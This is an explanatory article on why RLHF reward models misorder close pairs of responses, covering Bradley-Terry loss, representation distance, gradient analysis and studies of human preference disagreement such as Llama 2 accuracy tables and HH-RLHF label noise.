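# Why reward models misorder close pairs of responses, and how preference benchmarks measure it

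## Reward models and what it means for two responses to be close

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for better responses. AI companies use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which somebody preferred one to the other. It usually scores a good response above a bad one, but it makes many more mistakes when the two responses are close.

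In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, a publicly available reward model scored three one-sentence accounts of Schrödinger's cat, the imaginary animal that sits in a sealed box with a radioactive atom and counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct account, in which the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon in which the states of two particles depend on each other, made the sentence false, and this version scored 4.47. A longer version with the same error and an added clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" scored 4.66.

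So the physics error lowered the score by 0.01, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher score to length. That is plausible, but we can't tell from three sentences whether the clause raised the score through its length or its content.

### RLHF in three steps

Nobody can write down a formula for what people like in a piece of text, so RLHF learns one from comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI built in 2022. The recipe starts with a language model that already answers questions instead of just continuing the text it is given.

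Developers first collect preference pairs. Labelers read a prompt and usually two responses, then pick the better one. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes variants in which labelers may also declare a tie, mark on a scale how much better the winner is, or rank four or more responses at once. The usual training record is still a prompt with one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. Lambert notes that developers mostly discard the strength of the preference, so a choice between responses the labeler found about equally good leaves the same record as a choice based on a fatal bug in one of them.

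Step two is to train the reward model on those pairs. Developers usually take a copy of a language model and fit a new last part to it. A language model turns the text it reads into vectors, long lists of numbers, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Ordinarily it uses the latest vector to predict the next token. In a reward model, a linear layer takes the vector at the final token, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

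score = w · h + c

Here h is the vector for the whole prompt and response, w is the list of weights, and c is a constant. Anything the model has computed about a response can affect the score only through this sum.

Step three uses the reward model's scores to train the policy, the language model that developers want to improve. The policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them in place of the labeler, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

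### From comparisons to scores

The reward model has to learn numerical scores from labels that record only wins and losses. The Bradley-Terry model (1952) makes this possible by assuming that every item has a hidden strength and that each comparison reflects those strengths with some noise. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), expresses the same idea in economic terms, describing the labels as partial observations of an underlying utility function.

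If response A scores a and response B scores b, the model's probability that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, then exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 10.11, is 0.73. The model predicts that 73 people in 100 will prefer A. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result because only the difference matters, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

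Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels it has seen as probable as possible. This amounts to minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + exp(−gap))

where the score gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. With a gap of 1.0 the loss is 0.31. With no gap it is 0.69, and with a gap of −1.0, meaning that the reward model has the pair in the wrong order, it is 1.31.

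Under this formula, if a share p of people prefer A, the best-fitting gap is log(p / (1 − p)). That is 0.08 when people split 52 to 48, and 4.6 when 99 in 100 agree. A small gap is therefore correct only when people are divided. But a typical dataset holds each pair once, with one label, and the loss on that record keeps falling as the gap grows, even if the labeler only slightly preferred one response. Only similar pairs with the opposite label can keep the gap from growing.

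The scores for the cat sentences do not convert into probabilities in this way because they come from a model trained on ratings of separate attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, which it combines with weights. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) built a model of this kind in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. The order of the three scores still means what it would for any reward model, but a difference of 0.01 does not mean that 50.25% of people would pick the correct sentence.

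### Measuring the scores and using them

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Lambert and colleagues scored RewardBench, an early and widely used benchmark, this way. The measure ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. Among the cat sentences, the correct one scores 0.01 above its one-word corruption, which counts as a full success, and 0.18 below the longer false one, which counts as a full failure.

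The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. If the three cat sentences were the candidates, the user would get the long false one.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model itself, and developers have often used it for the third step of RLHF. For each response, PPO computes an advantage, which is roughly how much higher the response scored than expected for the policy on that prompt. It makes the response's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO limits how much one round of updates can change those probabilities, and developers usually also subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy drifts from its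 starting point.

The size of the scores matters here, whereas best-of-N depends only on which score is highest. Suppose the policy had written the three cat sentences and the expected score was their average, 4.54. The correct sentence would then have an advantage of about −0.06, so PPO would make it less likely. It would make the long false sentence, with an advantage of +0.12, more likely.

A generative reward model is a language model that reads the prompt, the responses and instructions for judging, then writes an assessment and a verdict instead of computing a score through a linear layer. Lambert reproduces a well-known set of these instructions that allows a verdict for either response or a tie. A model that gives each response a single score has no separate way to express a tie and can only give the two responses nearly the same score.

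### Close in quality, in wording, or inside the model

Two responses are close in true quality, or a near tie, when they are almost equally good, so that people disagree about which is better or barely care. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printed both results, and asked which was better. No fact settles that question, as one would for a question about who is president. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter example, the request "Name a color of the rainbow", to which "red" and "green" are equally valid answers even though they have no words in common.

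Two responses are close in wording when their texts are almost the same, but their quality may be similar or very different. Replacing "until observed" with "until someone looks" in the correct cat sentence shouldn't make it worse, but replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes it false. A subtle-error pair is a pair of nearly identical texts in which one contains a mistake that makes it clearly worse.

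In code, changing one letter can break a correct program. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives two versions of a function that should return the largest prime factor of a non-prime number n. Both try every candidate j from 2 up to n. The working version keeps j if it divides n and passes the test `isPrime(j)`. The broken version calls `isPrime(n)` instead. Since n is never prime, that test always fails, and the function returns its starting value, 1, for every valid input. For 13,195, it returns 1 when the right answer is 29. A reward model that Xie and colleagues trained with the standard Bradley-Terry loss failed to rank the correct version above the broken one.

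Some subtle errors affect fewer inputs. In another of their pairs, the programs convert grade averages into letters, and the faulty one differs only in giving "E+" instead of "E" to a student with an average of 0.0. It would grade most classes correctly, but it is still wrong and would fail a test that included such a student.

The remaining kind of closeness is internal to the reward model. The representation distance of a pair is the distance between the two vectors h that go into the linear layer. Its connection with the scores follows from the formula for the score. Subtract one response's score from the other's and the constant drops out:

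score gap = w · (h₁ − h₂)

with h₁ for the chosen response and h₂ for the rejected one. The gap can never be larger than the length of w times the representation distance. If w has length 1 and the vectors are 0.01 apart, the scores differ by at most 0.01, whatever the texts contain. The reverse does not hold. Vectors can lie far apart and still score the same, so long as they differ only in directions that the weights ignore. In two dimensions, with w = (1, 0), the vectors (2, 5) and (2, −5) are 10 apart and both score 2. Something like that would be ideal for "red" and "green": the model registers that the answers are different and gives them the same score anyway.

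The representation distance between two responses depends on the reward model as well as the responses. The same responses have different vectors in a different model, and the vectors also change during training. Xie and colleagues compare two pairs of responses. In one pair, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, and the two are far apart in the model they examined. The other pair consists of two programs that differ by one logical error, and these are close together. People clearly prefer one response in each pair. Xie and colleagues also point out that a small distance can have two causes. The responses may be near-duplicates of similar quality, or the model may have failed to separate responses that any competent reader would tell apart. We can't tell which from the distance alone, and this matters because the distance also affects how strongly the standard loss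 corrects a mistake.

### What a wrong order costs

On a scale of true quality from 0 to 10, two goldfish poems might score 7.1 and 7.0. If best-of-N returns the worse one, the user loses 0.1 points and won't notice. The working prime-factor function might score 9 and the broken one 1, so the same kind of mistake loses 8 points. Pairwise accuracy counts each of these mistakes as one error.

On the poems, the reward model may not have made an error. If people split 52 to 48, a reward model that always sides with the majority will still disagree with 48 of every 100 labelers, so some apparent misordering of near ties is disagreement among people. People have no similar reason to disagree about a program that returns 1 for every input.

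A reward model's error on a subtle-error pair can compound during training. Each time the policy writes both a right answer and a slightly wrong one, and the wrong one scores higher, PPO makes the mistake a little more likely. The policy then writes the mistake more often, which gives the reward model more chances to reward it. The size of this effect depends on how often the policy writes such pairs, and on whether the reward model's errors mostly push the policy in the same direction or cancel out.

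Misordering near ties can still do harm if the errors all lean in one direction. If the longer of two equally good answers always scores a little higher, training steadily pushes the policy toward longer answers. The size of the gap can also do harm, even when every pair is in the right order. Suppose "red" scores 5.0, "green" 3.0, and "brown", which is not in the rainbow, 2.5. Both right answers beat the wrong one, so pairwise accuracy is perfect. But the gap between the two right answers is four times the gap between "green" and "brown", so a policy trained on these scores increases its reward more by moving from "green" to "red" than by moving from "brown" to "green". For this reason, Malik and colleagues argue that the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right ones.

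## Mathematical analysis of training on close pairs

### Errors in the scores

Suppose a reward model's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an error, and that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s. If response A is better than response B by a true gap Δ, the model misorders them whenever B's error exceeds A's by more than Δ. How often this happens depends on whether the two errors tend to rise and fall together. If their correlation is ρ, their difference has a variance of s² + s² − 2ρs², or 2s²(1 − ρ), which gives

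P(misordered) = Φ(−Δ / (s√(2(1 − ρ))))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

With s = 1 and unrelated errors (ρ = 0), the model misorders 44% of pairs at a true gap of 0.2, 24% at a gap of 1 and 2% at a gap of 3. Its errors on individual responses are equally large in all three cases, but a smaller gap takes less error to reverse.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces the version with ρ = 0 to Thurstone's 1927 model of two players whose performance varies from game to game. If the variation follows a skewed Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one, the same reasoning gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

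A reward model probably makes similar errors on two nearly identical texts. If it overrates long answers, it will overrate two answers of the same length by about the same amount, and this shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. At a true gap of 0.2, the misordering rate falls from 44% with uncorrelated errors to 33% when the correlation ρ is 0.9, and to 8% when it is 0.99.

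The formula predicts too few misorderings for subtle-error pairs, which combine a large true gap with almost identical wording. At Δ = 3 and ρ = 0.9, it predicts about one in a hundred billion pairs, but reward models do misorder such pairs, as with the two prime-factor functions that differ by one letter. The error there can't be random noise around the true quality. A model that gives the broken function about the same score as the working one has made an error almost as large as the true gap, and always in the broken function's favor.

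We can allow for this by supposing that the scores reflect only a fraction of the true gap. If the fraction is 5%, a true gap of 3 counts as 0.15, and at ρ = 0.9 the misordering rate is 37%. Random error therefore explains near ties well, but for subtle errors we also need to know why the scores reflect so little of the difference.

### The cap on the score gap

Part of the reason may lie in the linear score layer, which can't produce a gap larger than the length of w times the representation distance. How close a pair comes to that cap depends on an angle:

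score gap = |w| × representation distance × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the weights w and the difference between the two responses' vectors, h₁ − h₂.

To express 99-to-1 agreement, the model needs a reward gap of 4.6. If two vectors are 2 apart, w must have a length of at least 2.3, and that length is enough only if the difference between the vectors points exactly along w. In a space with 2,000 dimensions, the cosine between w and a randomly chosen direction is typically about 0.02, which would reduce the gap to about 0.1.

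Lengthening w doesn't solve this, because it multiplies every gap by the same number and so never changes the order of a pair. It also raises the cap for distant pairs. A weight vector of length 2.3 allows a gap of up to 4.6 at distance 2 and up to 46 at distance 20. To correct a misordered close pair, training has to change the direction of w, or change the backbone (the language model underneath the score layer) so that the preferred response's vector lies further along w than the other's.

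The cap limits only the size of the score gap. Unless the two vectors are identical, some choice of weights will put the pair in the right order, though perhaps by a tiny margin. That is enough for pairwise accuracy and best-of-N. It is less useful for PPO, because a score advantage of 0.05 provides almost no incentive to favor a working program.

### How distance affects a training step

Training adjusts the reward model using the gradient of the loss, a list of how fast the loss changes with each parameter. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and the gradient's length (its norm) determines how far the model moves. Xie and colleagues split the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss for one pair into two factors.

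The loss is log(1 + exp(−gap)). Its derivative with respect to the gap is

−1 / (1 + exp(gap)) = −(1 − P)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the chosen response winning. Xie and colleagues call 1 − P the prediction error. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, between 0.5 and 1 when the model has the pair in the wrong order, and close to 0 when the chosen response is far ahead. By the chain rule,

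gradient of the loss = −(1 − P) × gradient of the gap

The gradient of the gap measures the model's sensitivity to the pair, meaning how much the gap changes when the parameters change. For the score layer we can calculate it exactly. The gap is w · (h₁ − h₂), so its derivative with respect to each weight is the corresponding entry of h₁ − h₂, and the length of that list of derivatives is the representation distance. At the score layer, then,

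gradient norm = (1 − P) × representation distance

The backbone takes more work. Changing a backbone parameter moves both h₁ and h₂, and the gap changes only if they move differently. Let J₁ and J₂ be the tables of derivatives (Jacobians) that record how each entry of h₁ and h₂ responds to each backbone parameter. The gradient of the gap is then (J₁ − J₂)ᵀw, and its length is at most |w| × |J₁ − J₂|. Xie and colleagues now assume that two responses with similar vectors also have similar Jacobians, so that |J₁ − J₂| is at most some constant L times the representation distance. Combining the two sets of parameters with Pythagoras' theorem gives

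gradient norm of the whole model ≤ (1 − P) × representation distance × √(1 + (L|w|)²)

The table compares a close pair in the wrong order with a distant pair in the right order. The last row shows the effect of updating the score layer by one step for each pair separately, with a learning rate (the step-size multiplier) of 0.01.

| | Close pair, wrong order | Distant pair, right order |
|---|---|---|
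| Score gap | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Representation distance | 2 | 20 |
| Gradient norm at the score layer | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Score gap after one step | −0.475 | +2.23 |

Only the close pair needs correcting, and its prediction error is more than three times that of the distant pair. But the responses in the distant pair are ten times as far apart, so that pair's gradient is about three times as large.

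The effect on the gaps is more lopsided still. With learning rate η, one step changes w by η(1 − P)(h₁ − h₂). To find the change in the pair's own gap, we multiply by h₁ − h₂ again:

change in gap = η × (1 − P) × representation distance²

A distant pair causes a larger change in the weights, and its gap also responds more to any given change. The close pair's gap rises by 0.025 and the distant pair's by 0.73, about 29 times as much. If the vectors stayed fixed, the close pair would need about 22 such steps to reach a tie.

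### Objections to the gradient argument

The usual account of this gradient is more reassuring. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) writes out both factors but interprets only the prediction error, calling it "a form of implicit hard-example mining". Training does put less weight on a pair as the model becomes confident in the correct order. But Roitman also writes that the gradients are largest when the two scores are similar, which is false even at a fixed distance, because the prediction error is 0.5 at a tie and 0.95 when the rejected response is ahead by 3.

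This factor eventually helps the close pair in the table. Once the distant pair's gap passes about 2.7, its prediction error is so small that the close pair has the larger gradient. But a misordered pair's prediction error can be at most twice that of a tied pair, which is small compared with a tenfold difference in distance. The close pair may therefore have the smaller gradient until the model has become confident about the distant ones. Many pairs are also used only once in training, as in Xie and colleagues' work, so correcting a misordered close pair depends on training with other pairs that reflect the same distinction.

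The result is weaker for the backbone than for the score layer, because the formula gives only an upper bound on the backbone's gradient. The backbones that Xie and colleagues trained have billions of parameters, while the score layer has at most a few thousand weights. If L|w| were 3, the gradient for the whole model could be up to √10, or about 3.2, times the score-layer gradient. The close pair's total gradient could then be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.9, and the distant pair's would be at least 3.6, so we couldn't be sure which was larger.

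The bound also needs the assumption about Jacobians, which a simple backbone can violate. Suppose a backbone has two parameters, a and b, and represents the chosen response by the number a and the rejected one by the number b. If both parameters equal 1, the representation distance and the gradient at the score layer are both 0. But with w = 1, the gradient for the backbone has length 0.71, so no constant L makes the bound hold. A gradient descent step raises a and lowers b, which immediately separates the responses.

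The assumption is more plausible for two programs that differ by one letter, because the backbone does nearly the same computation on both. Xie and colleagues did not prove the assumption, but they measured a strong correlation between representation distance and the full sensitivity in both of their models. In one model, the correlation was strong only after some initial training.

They also acknowledge that they analyzed the size of gradients but not their direction, which determines how one pair's training step affects another pair. A step on the distant pair in the table changes the close pair's gap by an amount that depends on the angle between the two difference vectors. If the cosine of that angle is 0.3, the close pair's gap rises by 0.022, almost as much as from its own step. If the cosine is −0.3, the gap falls by 0.022, which cancels nearly all the progress from its own step. If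 the vectors are perpendicular, the distant pair's step on the score layer has no effect on the close pair.

So large gradients from distant pairs don't necessarily outweigh the small ones from close pairs. They do harm when the directions conflict, for instance when a careful but wrong answer resembles the winners of many other comparisons.

Distant pairs can also slow learning on close pairs, because every pair shares the same learning rate. Suppose the data contain a distant pair twice, with opposite labels. The loss is then lowest when the reward gap is 0, and gradient descent on the score layer will settle there only if the learning rate is below 8 divided by the distance squared. Above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the last. The limit is 0.02 at a distance of 20 and 2 at a distance of 2, so a learning rate low enough for the distant pairs is much lower than the close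 pairs alone would allow.

The choice of optimizer matters too. Xie and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in which larger gradients produce larger steps. Adam, another common optimizer, divides each parameter's step by a running average of that parameter's recent gradient sizes. This removes the overall scale of the gradients, and it can help a close pair whose gradient falls mainly on parameters that distant pairs seldom affect. Adam doesn't equalize the pairs within a batch, however, because it rescales only their combined gradient.

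Even where the argument holds, a weak update isn't always bad. When two responses are close because they are almost equally good, the label is partly random, and a strong update would teach the model to fit that noise. But a small distance also weakens the update when the label is certain.

### Why comparisons between close responses can be informative

Sun and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that developers should compare responses that are relatively close in reward. They start by questioning whether the Bradley-Terry model suits this task at all. People also use it to rank chatbots, and one such ranking drew on more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, an average of over 26,000 each. In reward model training, a response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses give only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate strengths takes at least on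 the order of N log N.

A reward model avoids this problem by computing each score from the response's vector instead of estimating a separate strength for every response. One comparison therefore also provides evidence about other responses with similar vectors.

Sun and colleagues analyze a neural network that computes scores from fixed vectors supplied by a language model. They prove that its predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that true quality varies smoothly with the vector, that few comparisons are between responses with extremely different rewards, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

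The guarantee is a slow one. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks with the number of comparisons n as

n^(−a / (a + d))

where d is the number of entries in each vector and a is larger when the true reward is smoother. With a = 4 and d = 2,000, a thousand times as many comparisons would reduce this term by only 1.4%. The theorem therefore tells us that the method is sound in the long run, but it can't explain why reward models do well after tens of thousands of comparisons. It also doesn't cover a backbone that changes during training.

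The advice about close responses comes from the next step, in which Sun and colleagues convert errors in probability into errors in reward. For small errors, this means dividing by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response beats the other. An error of one percentage point makes the reward gap wrong by 0.04 if the model predicts 51% when the truth is 50%, but by 0.70 if it predicts 98% when the truth is 99%.

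The quantity p(1 − p) also measures how much we can learn about the reward gap from one label. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives it as the label's Fisher information under the Bradley-Terry model. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation lets us estimate an unknown number. It is 0.25 when people split evenly and 0.0099 when they split 99 to 1, a ratio of about 25. A comparison with an obvious winner can show that the gap is large, but we learn little about how large. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, liken such a comparison to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

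This doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues, because Sun and colleagues use "close" for responses with similar rewards, while Xie and colleagues use it for responses with similar vectors. The rainbow answers "red" and "green" can have similar rewards but very different vectors.

Shen and colleagues put both kinds of closeness into one formula. For a linear score layer on fixed vectors, the Fisher information that one comparison provides about the weights is

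p(1 − p) × (h₁ − h₂)(h₁ − h₂)ᵀ

The product of the two difference vectors is a matrix that records the directions in which the comparison is informative. Its diagonal entries sum to p(1 − p) × distance², so the most informative pairs are close in reward and far apart in representation. For a pair with a reward gap of 0.2, the sum is about 99 at a distance of 20 and about 1 at a distance of 2. For a pair with a gap of 4.6, it is about 4 at a distance of 20.

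If the model's probabilities are right, the total equals the average squared length of the gradient at the score layer. A label produces a gradient of length (1 − p) × distance with probability p, and of length p × distance with probability 1 − p, so the average squared length is p(1 − p) × distance². The total is about 0.9 for the misordered close pair in the table and about 60 for the distant pair, so the distant pair's gradient is longer partly because that pair is more informative about w.

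That weakens the case for treating long gradients from distant pairs as mere distortion, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. First, a distant pair gives information about the direction in which its own vectors differ, which may not be the direction that separates a working program from a broken one. Second, the formula treats the vectors as fixed, so it leaves out the most useful effect a subtle-error pair could have, which is to train the backbone to move the two vectors apart.

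Shen and colleagues tested the formula as a rule for choosing which pairs to label. They trained small networks on fixed vectors from three open language models and used an existing reward model in place of human labelers. In each round, eight rules selected pairs from a pool. The best results came from two rules that maximize the determinant of the summed information matrix, which favors a set of pairs that covers many directions. Networks trained on the pairs these two rules selected ranked 500 responses to each test prompt more accurately, and picked better responses by best-of-500, than networks trained on pairs selected only for closeness in reward (predictions nearest to 50%).

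Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt with an existing reward model and formed training pairs from the two in the middle of the ranking. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve best-of-N selection at all. Pairs made from the best and worst responses worked much better, and so did comparisons between responses to different prompts. Two responses drawn at random had about the same average reward difference as the middle pair, so ordinary data may be closer to the middle pairs than to the best-and-worst pairs.

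A label can provide a lot of information about the size of a gap but very little about its sign. With a true gap of 0.2, about 55% of labels favor the better response, and it would take roughly 400 labels to put that share two standard errors above one half. With a gap of 3, a single label is right 95% of the time. In the experiment, the simulated labelers also made more mistakes when the gap was small, so the middle pairs had many labels that favored the worse response.

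Sun and colleagues' guarantee about ordering becomes uninformative at the same point. They prove a lower bound on how often a reward model that agrees with nearly all the labels puts a pair in the correct order. The bound is roughly the square of the labelers' accuracy, so it is 90% when labelers are right 95% of the time but only 30% when they are right 55% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

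## Studies of human judgments on nearly equal responses

### How many votes a near tie needs

When the true gap between two responses is 0.2, only about 55% of labels favor the better one. A perfect reward model would always score the better response higher, so it would agree with only about 55% of the labels. This maximum agreement rises to 73% at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3.

People agree with each other less often than they agree with the perfect model. Two people agree if both pick the better response or both pick the worse one. At a gap of 0.2, the chance of that is 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%.

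Enough votes would reveal the right order. Suppose we accept a 5% risk of declaring a winner when the responses are equally good (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real 55% majority (80% power). The number of votes we need is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for that significance and power, and 0.05 is the majority's lead over one half. With 400 votes the expected result is only just significant, so the actual result would fall short about half the time. A gap of 1 needs about 34 votes, and a gap of 3 needs fewer than ten.

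Preference datasets usually have one to five votes per pair. With so few votes, a near tie can look like a clear win. If each of three people has a 55% chance of preferring response A, all three will vote the same way about 26% of the time.

### Accuracy by strength of preference

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, breaks down reward-model accuracy by how strongly people preferred the response they chose. Annotators wrote a prompt, read responses from two versions of the model and had to pick one, then marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta collected more than a million such comparisons, trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested both on held-out pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked the same way as the annotators.

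| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 |
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 |
| Helpfulness model, safety pairs | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 |

In the weakest category, each model scores about 55% on the pairs it was meant for. If every pair in that category had a true gap of 0.2, a perfect model would also score about 55%, so the score alone can't show that the reward models made errors.

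Comparing the two models on the same pairs is more informative because the labels are the same for both. On helpfulness pairs with a significantly better response, the helpfulness model scores 16 points higher than the safety model, so at least 16 points of the safety model's shortfall come from the model rather than the labels. In the weakest preference category, the helpfulness model scores only 2.5 points higher, even though it is much better suited to the task.

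Each strength rating comes from the person who made the choice. This is a weakness because someone who finds a response significantly better may be the only one who does. However, Meta reports that annotators agreed more often on the more distinct pairs.

Meta argues that accuracy on pairs of distinct responses matters most for improving the chatbot, and mistakes on those pairs do harm quality more. But such pairs became scarcer during the project. Newer versions of the model wrote the responses over 14 weekly batches, and the share of pairs in the weakest preference category rose sharply because both answers were often good. A reward model's overall accuracy can therefore fall even if its accuracy in each preference category stays the same.

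A low overall score doesn't by itself show that near ties are the cause, however. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots already in public use, reward models scored about 55–60% on new batches of static chats and 50–55% on interactive ones. The report doesn't break down these scores by how close the responses were, and they may be due as much to a change in the kind of conversation as to near ties.

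### Ten reward models trained on the same labels

When a reward model disagrees with a label, either could be wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, studied this using HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that Anthropic's crowd workers labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, then averaged the ten gaps between the two responses' scores for each pair.

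The average gap was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. Many other averages were close to zero. In one such pair, the replies to a request for help with a running routine were "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The average gap was 0.0027, and it's hard to see a reason to prefer either reply.

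Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, label the validation pairs. Among the 500 pairs with the highest average gaps, GPT-4 agreed with the human label 95.6% of the time. Agreement was 54.4% for pairs with gaps near zero and 16.4% for the 500 with the lowest gaps.

On most of the lowest-gap pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the reward models rather than the human label. This is good evidence that the models ordered those pairs correctly and the labels were wrong, but it isn't proof, because GPT-4 may share some of the models' biases, such as favoring longer answers. The near-zero group looks like real near ties. If most of its pairs had been correctly labeled and differed by a subtle error, GPT-4 should have spotted many of the errors and agreed with the labels more often.

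In another experiment, they sorted the training pairs by average gap, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new model on each group. The two lowest groups produced models that did worse than guessing on validation pairs. The next two produced models that did about as well as guessing, and the other six produced useful ones. After they reversed the labels in the two lowest groups, those groups also produced useful models.

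This second result is weaker evidence of labeling mistakes than it seems, because differences in taste could also produce it. Suppose people split evenly between short and long answers on some pairs, and the ten models favor the long ones. Sorting by gap would then put the votes for short answers in the lowest groups. A model trained only on those votes would learn to prefer short answers and would fail wherever most people like long ones.

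The pattern also appears outside HH-RLHF, and in models tested on data they weren't trained on. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an independent reward model scored the rejected response higher in a noticeable share of pairs from several public datasets.

### Indifference, mistakes and different values

People may split 55 to 45 between two responses because they are all nearly indifferent, because two groups have firm and opposite preferences, or because one response is clearly better and many people miss the reason. The best-fitting score gap is 0.2 in every case, so it doesn't indicate the cause of the split.

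Asking people to repeat a comparison can show how firm their preferences are, since they tend to switch more often when they barely prefer one response. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 judgments. They chose the same response in 17 of the 29 cases (58.6%) where they had first rated it slightly better, and in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had rated it much better.

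The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few judgments it could easily be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some of the mismatches may not be reversals. Participants sometimes changed their answers even though the paired responses were clearly different in wording and the researchers had selected them for substantial differences in content.

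Firm disagreement is also common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators per pair). They counted a pair as disputed if annotators picked different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

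Zhang and colleagues then sorted a sample of disputed pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in a response in only 14% and 24%. In one disputed pair, the responses to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and it would not be a mistake to prefer either one. The researchers agreed only moderately on how to sort the pairs, so the percentages are rough.

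Annotators who want the same thing can also disagree when a response contains an error that only some of them notice. More careful annotators would resolve that kind of disagreement, but not one about length.

Reward models should give disputed pairs small score gaps, but the standard models that Zhang and colleagues tested did not. One model, trained on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings, gave an average gap of 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 for the most strongly disputed pairs, and 0.86 where most annotators saw a tie. Across the standard models, a randomly chosen disputed pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair only 40% to 49% of the time, which is slightly worse than chance, so small gaps were not a sign of disagreement.

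Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote gives the reward model conflicting labels, which should keep the gap between two responses' scores from growing. On MultiPref, this lowered the average predicted probability for agreed winners from 0.79 to 0.67, and for ties from 0.66 to 0.58. The gaps shrank for both kinds of pairs but still did not help find disputed pairs. Models that predict a spread of scores for each response were better at finding them, scoring up to 65% on the same test.

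Repeated ratings in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also often formed separate clusters instead of scattering around an average. Such clusters would come from groups of raters with opposing preferences, not from general indifference.

### Why paraphrases looked no harder in one study

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the finding that close pairs are harder. Three annotators marked which of 150 pairs from six datasets were indistinguishable paraphrases. They also estimated how ten people would vote on each pair, and the researchers compared the average estimate with a reward model's predicted probability.

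The correlation between the two was 0.631 on the 26 indistinguishable pairs and 0.640 on the other 124. The average error in the predicted vote share was 0.176 on the indistinguishable pairs and 0.244 on the others, so by that measure the model did better on paraphrases.

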